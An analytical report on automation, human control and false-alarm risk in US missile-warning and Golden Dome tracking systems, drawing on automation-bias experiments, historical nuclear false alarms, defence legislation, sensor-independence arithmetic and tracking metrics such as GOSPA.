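General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, said at an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026 that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" (both quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

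This is a plan for a system that mostly does not exist yet. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports that Guetlein expects a first stage by 2028, to defend against a small attack or one by a "rogue nation", and the full version by 2035. Its reporter suggests that the first stage could consist largely of existing ground-based interceptors with some additions. Those interceptors hit missiles after burnout, so they leave more time for approval than a weapon in orbit would.

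In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson says that the first large tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. The Army has a more methodical plan for its part. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), it will first define what human operators do at each terminal, and then the data sources involved. This should at least show which human judgements the Army would be automating.

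Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but object that nobody has publicly said who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also ask which engagements the system may then start by itself, and what happens if an adversary learns how to trigger the change.

The problem is worse in a surprise attack, because it would begin in peacetime, when every action is supposed to need human approval. If officials took more than three minutes to change the setting, the first missiles would burn out before the automation started. Golden Dome could therefore intercept a surprise attack during boost only if people approved shots within seconds, or if the peacetime setting already allowed some automatic ones. It is unclear from Guetlein's reported remarks which would apply.

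### How strong is the case for automation?

Speed is the strongest argument for automation, but it applies only to some decisions. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, thinks missile defence against hypersonic salvos has to work without human input because there is so little time to respond (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). The boost-phase arithmetic supports her on space-based interceptors. It gives much less support to automating the judgement that the country is under attack, because an intercontinental missile leaves many minutes to make it.

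People can also make some decisions in advance. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds because people have already written and rehearsed the rules. The example is useful, but a mistake has very different consequences when the decision is whether to intercept. A false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes. Firing an interceptor by mistake wastes a scarce weapon, might hit a space launch, and could look like an attack to other countries.

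Large raids are harder to handle by advance rules alone, because a person or software has to match interceptors to missiles as the raid develops. Software could propose a plan for the whole raid, and a commander could approve it once, far faster than approving 200 separate shots. The commander would then depend heavily on the accuracy of the track list. If 50 of 250 tracks were false and the plan sent one interceptor to every track, a fifth of those interceptors would be wasted, and the commander couldn't tell from the plan alone.

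Software is also consistent. It does not tire, and it treats the same data the same way at any hour. Human crews vary, which can help them catch each other's mistakes. Suppose 20 crews each face the same kind of ambiguous track, with an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging it. On average one crew gets it wrong, and the other 19 may notice. If all 20 results come from the same software, and it has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging that kind of track, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 20 are right and a 5 per cent chance that all 20 are wrong. The two arrangements may be equally good for an occasional drone, but relying on the same software is clearly worse for a nuclear warning.

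Supporters of automation can reply that engineers need to correct a software fault only once, while every new crew has to learn afresh, though someone has to find the fault first. They can also say that human oversight may exist in name only. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article mainly about cyber operations, asks whether the people supposedly in the loop are doing anything useful or have become a comfortable fiction. The question applies to missile defence too, although the article says automation is easier to justify in cyber operations, where lives are less directly at stake. A person with three seconds and no access to the evidence is a weak safeguard, but that can be a reason to provide better evidence as well as a reason to involve fewer people.

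### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Military experiments are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The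 experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those rates include many rounds in which the advice was correct. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. This is evidence against the fear that soldiers are especially prone to defer to AI.

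Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but do not claim to have shown it. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time. The public were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, though five rounds measure skill only roughly.

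The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure probably overstates aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is almost all of them.

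A more worrying result for missile warning is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were reliable, but in the experiment the advisers described as well tested were just as likely to be wrong as the others. A high confidence score for an unfamiliar missile could mislead a trained crew in the same way.

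Other research shows that the bias depends on experience. Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in 2022 and found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more susceptible than those with a lot. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Missile-warning software that is right for years would give its operators little reason to keep checking it.

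Errors of omission matter most where software filters the data, but the West Point experiment could not measure them, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. A 1999 laboratory experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did. Students monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a highly reliable but imperfect aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it, although both groups could see the event on their instruments. A warning crew may be worse off, because a discarded detection does not appear on any instrument.

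Design can probably help reduce misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective measures make people check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Showing a crew the patch of images behind a track would therefore be a better safeguard than showing them a sentence that explains the score.

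None of these experiments tested current missile-warning crews. The cadets were volunteers in a 12-minute survey, and real crews work in teams, with more training and far more at stake.

### The Patriot cases of 2003

In the best-known field example, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and killed both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification.

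The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such a missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they had little chance of getting a second opinion because they lacked their full communications equipment. A person approved the launch, but the software had already misclassified the target, and everything the crew could see was consistent with that classification.

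On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The people involved thought the engagement still needed their approval, but they were only supervising it.

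The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance afterwards and judged the system a success against ballistic missiles. Patriot had engaged all nine that threatened defended areas. The board also found that Patriot operated too automatically for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended more human oversight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the software millions of chances to misclassify an aircraft, so even a very low error rate was likely to lead to deaths.

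Less trust in the machine might have saved the Tornado, but automation bias does not explain every such disaster. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result under stress. More trust in the system might have saved the airliner. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe an attack in January 2024 in which nobody fired at a drone that approached Tower 22 in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning, and it killed three American soldiers.

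### What the rules cover

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political commitment with no way to verify it. It covers only the decision, so a president who relied on automated warnings to decide would still comply with it.

The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made a similar principle national policy, and Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connects the two. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, says that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, or the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action.

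Warning data is not among them. Section 1638 mentions early-warning networks only in a separate, non-binding passage, which says AI could strengthen their security. That may refer more to protecting the networks from attack than to finding missiles. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* interprets the passage more broadly, as permission to use AI in early warning while people keep control of the weapons. Encode is a campaign group that helped develop the section, so its interpretation is good evidence of what some supporters intended. The section sets no test for reliable warning, though "nuclear safeguards" could arguably include it.

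Defense Department directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons in general. Its central requirement, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Congressional Research Service analyst cited in the same paper explains that this does not require manual control, and that a person may assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

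The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a tracking satellite on its own. It would cover a Golden Dome interceptor, which the Pentagon would presumably have to test together with the data it depends on. The directive would therefore affect tracking software indirectly, but only where the software guides a weapon. The rules may soon change. At the May 2026 hearing, Michael said the directive "absolutely needs updating".

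Later acts mostly add reporting duties. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, according to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements and explain why. Section 1533 requires a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and an assessment of the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Specialised warning software might have fewer users, and a simple threshold or tracking filter might not count as AI.

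GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act would have accelerated a platform that uses AI to combine data for early warning and missile defence, but the final act left it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the act sets planning and reporting requirements for Golden Dome. Its overview of the act's nuclear provisions mentions no rule on filtering warning data.

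The bills for 2027 are unfinished. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Another Senate bill, S. 4697 (GovInfo), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because of the word "or", a weapon system whose software only identifies targets would seem to qualify. A satellite might then count as part of a weapon if it automatically sends data to an interceptor, but not if it only issues warnings.

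The House passed its own version of the FY 2027 defense policy bill on 22 July 2026. The bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, including those that arise in testing and operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could apply to warning software more directly than any rule about weapons. The bill would also abolish the Space Development Agency, which buys the Tracking Layer. The Senate had not started its floor debate by that date. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

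| Text | Reaches warning data? | Reaches the use of weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | No | Yes, nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, 2025 act | Only as an opportunity for AI | Yes, nuclear weapons |
| Directive 3000.09 | Indirectly, if the data guides a weapon | Yes |
| Section 1061, 2026 act | No | Yes, through notices of waivers |
| Section 1533, 2026 act | Possibly, for large AI systems | Possibly, for large AI systems |
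| House bill for 2027 | Probably, through incident reports on AI | Probably, through incident reports on AI |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes, where the software is AI | Yes |

The political declaration in the last row is a US-led text that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It asks states to train anyone who uses military AI or approves its use to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Because it covers military AI in general, it would apply both to a crew reading AI-generated tracks and to an officer firing a missile. The declaration is not legally binding, and even a trained crew cannot see a track that the software has already deleted.

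## False alarms and the independence of sensors

When software reports a missile that does not exist, crews can often recognise the error if they have other evidence that the same fault could not affect. Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 show when such evidence helps. In a constellation of similar satellites, the number that detect a missile matters less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

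### Two American computer errors

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command centre in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. The missiles came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning display, and no sensor had detected any of them. The system automatically sent the same picture to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles.

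Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error to President Jimmy Carter in a memo reproduced in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles. A conference of senior officers dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

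The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, says that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion. It says that engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says that NORAD got a separate test facility for $16 million after the incident.

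A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate report, traces the error to the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) explains that NORAD's own screens stayed correct because they received their data by another route.

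The sensors again showed nothing, but this alarm took 32 minutes to end. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from several partly conflicting accounts. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines after about two minutes, and NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected a missile. The displays then showed missiles again, with different numbers at different command posts. Although everyone had concluded that the data was false, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference 24 minutes into the incident. Hart and Goldwater say he did so to close the matter. The conference also led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off.

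Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft and ended its alert only after 17 minutes. The 2023 reconstruction finds no good reason for these delays. It argues that operators followed their checklists and gave too much weight to random numbers on a screen, even though direct sensor data contradicted them. Hart and Goldwater were more satisfied because people had recognised the error and prevented any irreversible step.

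Their report also shows that a computer error was much more dangerous than an ordinary false detection. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, the command posts held about 3,850 first-level conferences, nearly all because sensors had detected something real or crews had changed a sensor's settings. NORAD estimated that its computers sent false information two or three times a year. Two of the four events that led to the next level of conference were computer errors. Roughly half of the computer errors therefore reached that level, compared with about one in 1,900 other events. The numbers are small and NORAD kept no records of computer errors before June 1980, but the difference is plausible. Crews dealt with doubtful detections every day, whereas a computer error could look like a finished report of an attack.

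### Sunlight in 1983

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the satellite Cosmos 1382. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that it was watching US missile fields from a height of almost 32,000 km, at a very shallow angle. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb sunlight reflected from the background. That night, the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the Sun were almost in line. High clouds probably reflected sunlight to the satellite from above most of the air that should have absorbed it. Forden and colleagues inferred this from the geometry, assuming that there were high clouds over Montana.

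The satellite system reported one launch, then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but the radars could detect a missile only once it had risen above their horizon. They gave up to 15 minutes of warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites, so an empty radar screen in the first 15 minutes was no evidence either way. There seems to be no public log showing exactly when the alarm ended.

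*Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) says that at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and that the Soviet Union planned to fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. At worst, its leaders would have issued a preliminary order that made retaliation possible. The article still praises Petrov, who could not know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* gives a less detailed and less convincing account, in which Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate.

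The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in geosynchronous orbit as a backup. It could then view the missile fields from two very different angles, and a cloud that reflects sunlight towards one satellite does not reflect it towards the other.

### A research rocket in 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, whose speed and stages resembled those of a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president with military commanders.

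The radar had correctly detected a rocket, but its crews misidentified it because they had not received the launch notice that Norway had sent Russia weeks earlier. Within minutes, by most accounts, radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. Russia has released no documents comparable to the American ones, and experts disagree about how seriously its commanders took the alarm.

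The missing launch notice might have resolved the doubt, but an infrared satellite could only have confirmed that the rocket was real.

### Confirming heat with radar

The United States has long relied on what Hart and Goldwater call "dual phenomenology", the use of two sensors that respond to different physical effects. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a burning motor, while a radar detects radio waves reflected by the missile itself. A sunlit cloud can look like a motor to the satellite, but it does not make a radar detect an object flying towards the United States.

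Radars also produce false alarms. In 1960, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a spent rocket body in low orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he thought were left. Neither the Moon nor the rocket body had a burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect.

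In an attack, according to Hart and Goldwater, satellites would detect the launches first. Coastal radars would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. This leaves several situations in which radar comes too late or cannot help:

- A long-range glider could reach 6 km per second. It would then cover the 800 km from a sea-level radar's horizon in little more than two minutes.
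- A space-based interceptor usually has to leave before any distant ground radar can detect the missile.
- Some regions have no suitable radar, and an attacker could destroy others early. Hart and Goldwater expected missiles from submarines to destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts.

In such cases, confirmation would have to come from another infrared satellite. One in geosynchronous orbit, with a different sensor and different software, would be a better check than a second satellite of the same design, but both would still depend on detecting heat.

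### How much an alert proves

Bayes' rule shows how much independence is worth. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the satellites detect an attack, and f the daily chance of a false alert, then

P(attack | alert) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1 in 100,000, d is 99 per cent and there is one false alert in ten years, so f is about 1 in 3,650. The chance that an alert signals a real attack is then 3.5 per cent, because attacks are even rarer than false alerts. Historically, false alerts have been more frequent than this. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, three false alarms led to a higher-level conference. At that rate, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent.

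Suppose a radar also detects 99 per cent of attacks and, when the satellites give a false alert, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falsely reporting an attack too. If both report an attack, the probability that it is real rises from 3.5 to 99.7 per cent. If the radar is working and should be able to detect the missiles but finds none, the probability falls to about 1 in 2,800. Until the missiles could have come over the radar's horizon, however, the probability stays at 3.5 per cent.

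This assumes that the two errors have nothing to do with each other. A *common-cause error* is one fault or condition that makes several sensors or processing steps wrong at the same time. Suppose that a share c of the false satellite alerts come from such a cause and always produce a false radar report too. The chance that the radar wrongly confirms a false alert is then

c + (1 − c) / 10,000

| Share of false alerts with a common cause | Chance of an attack when both report one |
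|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 78% |
| 1 in 10 | 26% |
| All | 3.5% |

If one false alert in ten has a common cause, a confirmed alert is still nearly three times as likely to be false as true. The crews could be 99 per cent sure of an attack only if common causes accounted for fewer than about one false alert in 3,800. Nobody could establish that from experience, because a system that produces one false alert every ten years would take 38,000 years to produce 3,800 of them.

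The result also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the satellite alert alone implies a 78 per cent chance of an attack. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had occurred during serious tension or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles.

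### When many satellites make the same mistake

A simple model from reliability engineering applies the same reasoning to a constellation. Let q be the chance that one satellite mistakes a particular scene for a missile, and β the share of those mistakes that every satellite would make. The chance that n satellites all make the mistake is roughly

βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

With q at 1 in 100 and β at 1 in 10, a second satellite cuts the chance of a false report from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 925. Even a hundred more satellites cannot bring it below 1 in 1,000, so reducing β would then lower it more than adding satellites would.

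The extra views are most useful against errors that depend on the viewing angle. A constellation would probably have exposed the 1983 glint, because other satellites would have viewed the same clouds without it. Separate satellites can also expose a hot pixel, a badly pointed sensor or a failing clock on a single satellite, but they are much less useful against faults in anything they share.

Shared software is the most obvious reason that satellites' false alarms may not be independent. If every satellite uses the same clutter filter and the filter mishandles an unusual cloud, several satellites may report a missile there. An update can also introduce a new fault across the constellation in a day. To catch such faults, operators could update one orbital plane at a time and compare its tracks with those from satellites still running the old version.

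Errors in orbital data or timing can produce wrong positions that look consistent. The software uses the Earth's rotation angle to place a track on a map. If that angle is ten seconds out of date, every launch point near the equator shifts by about 4.6 km, but the sight lines still meet because the same error has moved them all. A clock error of one second shared by all the satellites would misplace each of them by about 7 km along its orbit. Sight lines from satellites in different orbital planes would then often miss one another, but those from two satellites in the same plane would still cross, in the wrong place, if the missile were in that plane too.

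If a classifier's training data include no high ice clouds lit from a low angle, every satellite that uses the classifier may mistake such clouds for missiles, and adding more of these satellites does not fix the problem. Shared flaws can also cause satellites to miss real missiles, for instance if every satellite's motion model excludes the turns of a new glider.

Buying from several companies reduces these risks only if the companies do not rely on the same supplier. GAO found that several contractors in Tranches 1 and 2 share one provider of infrared payloads and clutter-suppression algorithms. Lessons from the demonstration satellites can therefore carry over, and a fix for one builder's satellites can help the others, but satellites from different builders may also make the same mistakes.

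Lessons from one tranche do not always carry over to the next, either. One Tranche 1 contractor told GAO that its supplier could not fully share what it had learned on Tranche 0 because of its earlier contract with a different company. In that case, the programme may have the shared risk without the full benefit of the supplier's experience.

Using different suppliers would help, but it would not make the errors independent. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers, who worked separately, the same specification for a simple missile-interception program, then ran the programs on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different people find the same problems difficult. Two companies that train filters on similar images of clouds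 could easily produce filters that fail on the same images.

The American errors of 1979 and 1980 arose downstream of the sensors, so more satellites would not have prevented them. Crews caught the errors because data from the satellites and some of the radars also reached the command posts directly. In the Tracking Layer, both kinds of track seem to reach users through SUPERNOVA, the common ground system. A fault in SUPERNOVA could corrupt both, and the second operations centre runs the same system. Geosynchronous satellites and radars would still provide an outside check if their data reached the crews by a separate route.

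### Whether many satellites make a crisis safer

*Crisis stability* means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first or to fire before it is sure. Better warning can reduce that pressure, because leaders who trust their sensors can wait. A constellation that covers the whole Earth from several angles should produce fewer false alarms from single satellites. It could also follow a missile long enough to show that it is heading somewhere harmless, as happened in 1995.

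The same caution can cause a commander to miss an attack. If two sensors with independent errors each detect 99 per cent of attacks, and a commander waits for both, the chance of a warning falls to 98 per cent. Requiring three satellites out of seven to agree would reduce the chance much less, because any three would be enough. Repeated false alarms may be a bigger danger. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to prevent false alarms from leading people to ignore a real one.

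Attacks on warning satellites are probably less destabilising when a country has many of them. If it has only a handful and loses two, its leaders may conclude that a nuclear attack is about to follow. Losing one out of hundreds would be less alarming, but it would still weaken the network. If one satellite in a Tranche 1 ring of seven fails, the Earth blocks the line between its neighbours and the ring becomes a chain. A second loss elsewhere in the ring would split the chain in two, and each part would need its own route to the ground.

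Because the Tracking Layer also supports missile defence, an enemy in a conventional war would have a reason to attack it to protect its own missiles. US leaders might not be able to tell whether the enemy wanted to get a few conventional missiles past the interceptors or to blind the United States before a nuclear strike. That risk already exists with the geosynchronous satellites, but it grows as the low-orbit satellites do more to guide interceptors.

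**Cyber intrusion** can cause a deliberate common-cause error. An intruder who reached the fusion software could add, delete or shift tracks, however many satellites were in orbit. Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. In theory, an enemy could cause a series of obvious false alarms and launch its missiles once the crews had stopped believing their screens. But crews trained to expect this might dismiss a real warning as an intrusion, so they need a separate source of data that they still trust.

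A rival sees how the United States responds to a false alarm but not the evidence that shows the alarm is false. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". In 1980, according to the National Security Archive, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A US official could not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

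Russia's warning satellites are in much worse condition than American ones. *Early warning*, a reference page on Russian forces, estimates that four of the current generation may have been working in January 2026, whereas reliable detection would probably take ten. Russian leaders may therefore have to depend mainly on radar, which leaves them less time to decide, and an American constellation does not change that. They may also worry that a United States with good tracking and many interceptors could strike first and stop most of the Russian missiles that survived. A rival that fears this might build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner, which would make its false alarms more dangerous.

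On balance, more satellites should make American warning steadier, as long as radar and the geosynchronous satellites remain separate checks. The effect on a rival is harder to judge and may well be negative if the satellites mainly support a large missile defense system. In either country, the plan for using nuclear weapons may matter more than the sensors. In 1983 the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so even a false alarm that convinced everyone would probably not have led to a launch.

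## Testing and auditing the filtering

Engineers can test how well the software finds missiles, but they cannot show from experience alone that false alerts are as rare as nuclear warning requires. Missed missiles are even harder to count, because the satellites discard most of the raw images that contain the evidence. The Tracking Layer has had few tests in orbit, and outsiders may find it hard to check its software.

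### What to measure

Seven measures cover most of what a user needs to know.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | Share of real missiles for which the software confirms a track | How late the track starts |
| False tracks per day | Confirmed tracks with no missile behind them | How convincing they look |
| Completeness | Share of a missile's time in view during which it has a track | Whether the track is accurate |
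| Purity | Share of a track's detections that come from one missile | Missiles without a track |
| Position error | Distance between the track and the missile | Missiles without a track |
| Latency | Time from the image to the message on a user's screen | Whether the message is right |
| Calibration | Match between confidence scores and how often the software is right | Whether the scores separate missiles from other events |

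Suppose a missile is in view for 180 seconds. The software confirms a track after 20 seconds, loses it for 10 seconds and then keeps it to the end. The track covers 150 of the 180 seconds, so its completeness is 83 per cent. If 150 of its 1,500 detections come from a second missile nearby, its purity is 90 per cent.

A filter can score better on some of these measures by losing difficult targets. If its position error is 200 m for each of nine missiles and 2 km for a tenth, dimmer one, the average error is 380 m. If engineers raise the threshold and the software loses the tenth missile, the average falls to 200 m, and the number of false tracks probably falls too. Testers therefore have to report all the measures for the same settings.

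Averages can also hide rare delays. If 99 messages take two seconds each and one takes a minute, the average latency is under three seconds, but a missile moving at 7 km per second travels 420 km in that minute.

Every measure except latency requires knowing which missiles were really there. In a planned test, the missile's own instruments can provide this information, but nobody has a complete list in normal operation.

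### One score for several errors

Researchers often want a single number for comparing trackers. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, proposed a score called GOSPA, which adds up the errors from misplaced, missed and false targets. In its usual form it is

GOSPA = min [Σ dᵢᵖ + (cᵖ/2)(missed + false)]^(1/p)

The calculation pairs tracks with real missiles in whichever way gives the lowest total. Here dᵢ is the distance between the track and the missile in pair i, and c is the largest error that still counts as a match. The value of p, which is at least 1, sets how heavily large errors count.

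Suppose there are three missiles and three tracks, with p = 1 and c = 10 km, so that each missed missile and each false track adds 5 km to the score. Two tracks are 1 km and 2 km from their missiles, and the third is hundreds of kilometres from any missile. The score is 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 13 km. If the third track were 4 km from the third missile, the score would be 7 km. If it were 12 km away, the score would be 13 km again, because a miss and a false track together add 10 km, which is less than the 12 km a match would add.

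An older score, OSPA, divides the total by the number of missiles or tracks, whichever is larger. With the same settings and no other errors, missing one missile out of two gives an OSPA score of 5 km, but missing one out of 200 gives only 0.05 km. The GOSPA score is 5 km in both cases, which suits missile warning better. *Spooky effect in optimal OSPA estimation and how GOSPA solves it* (2019) describes GOSPA's key property as the ability to separate the total into position errors, misses and false targets. Testers can therefore publish each part along with the total.

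The total GOSPA score can favour the wrong system. Suppose each miss or false track adds a penalty of 5 km. Filter A tracks all ten missiles in a raid with an error of 1 km each and adds two false tracks, for a score of 20 km. Filter B tracks eight with the same error, misses two and adds no false tracks. Its score is 18 km, which is better, although many commanders would prefer A. GOSPA must penalise misses and false tracks equally because it is symmetric. Swapping the real missiles with the reported ones turns every miss into a false track, and the score must stay the same. *GOSPA and T-GOSPA quasi-metrics for evaluation of multi-object tracking algorithms* (2025) uses quasi-metrics, which do not have to be symmetric and can therefore penalise a miss more than a false track.

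GOSPA also compares positions at a single moment, so its score does not change if the software swaps two missiles' labels when they cross. *A time-weighted metric for sets of trajectories to assess multi-object tracking algorithms* (2021) extends the comparison to whole paths and can weight some moments more than others. *Probabilistic Trajectory GOSPA* (2025) also includes the uncertainty that the tracker reports, so the score depends partly on calibration.

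The choice of c depends on how the data will be used. A track with an error of 4 km may be good enough for warning but useless for guiding an interceptor.

### Where the evidence can come from

No single test method covers all seven measures, and none gives strong evidence about a large raid.

| Evidence | What it shows well | What it cannot show | Use for a large raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | Performance against real clutter | Conditions that nobody recorded | Only with simulated missiles added |
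| Simulation | Errors, because the truth is known | Effects that nobody programmed | Any size, but only as realistic as the model |
| Planned missile tests | Tracking of a real missile on a measured path | Rare failures | Too few missiles |
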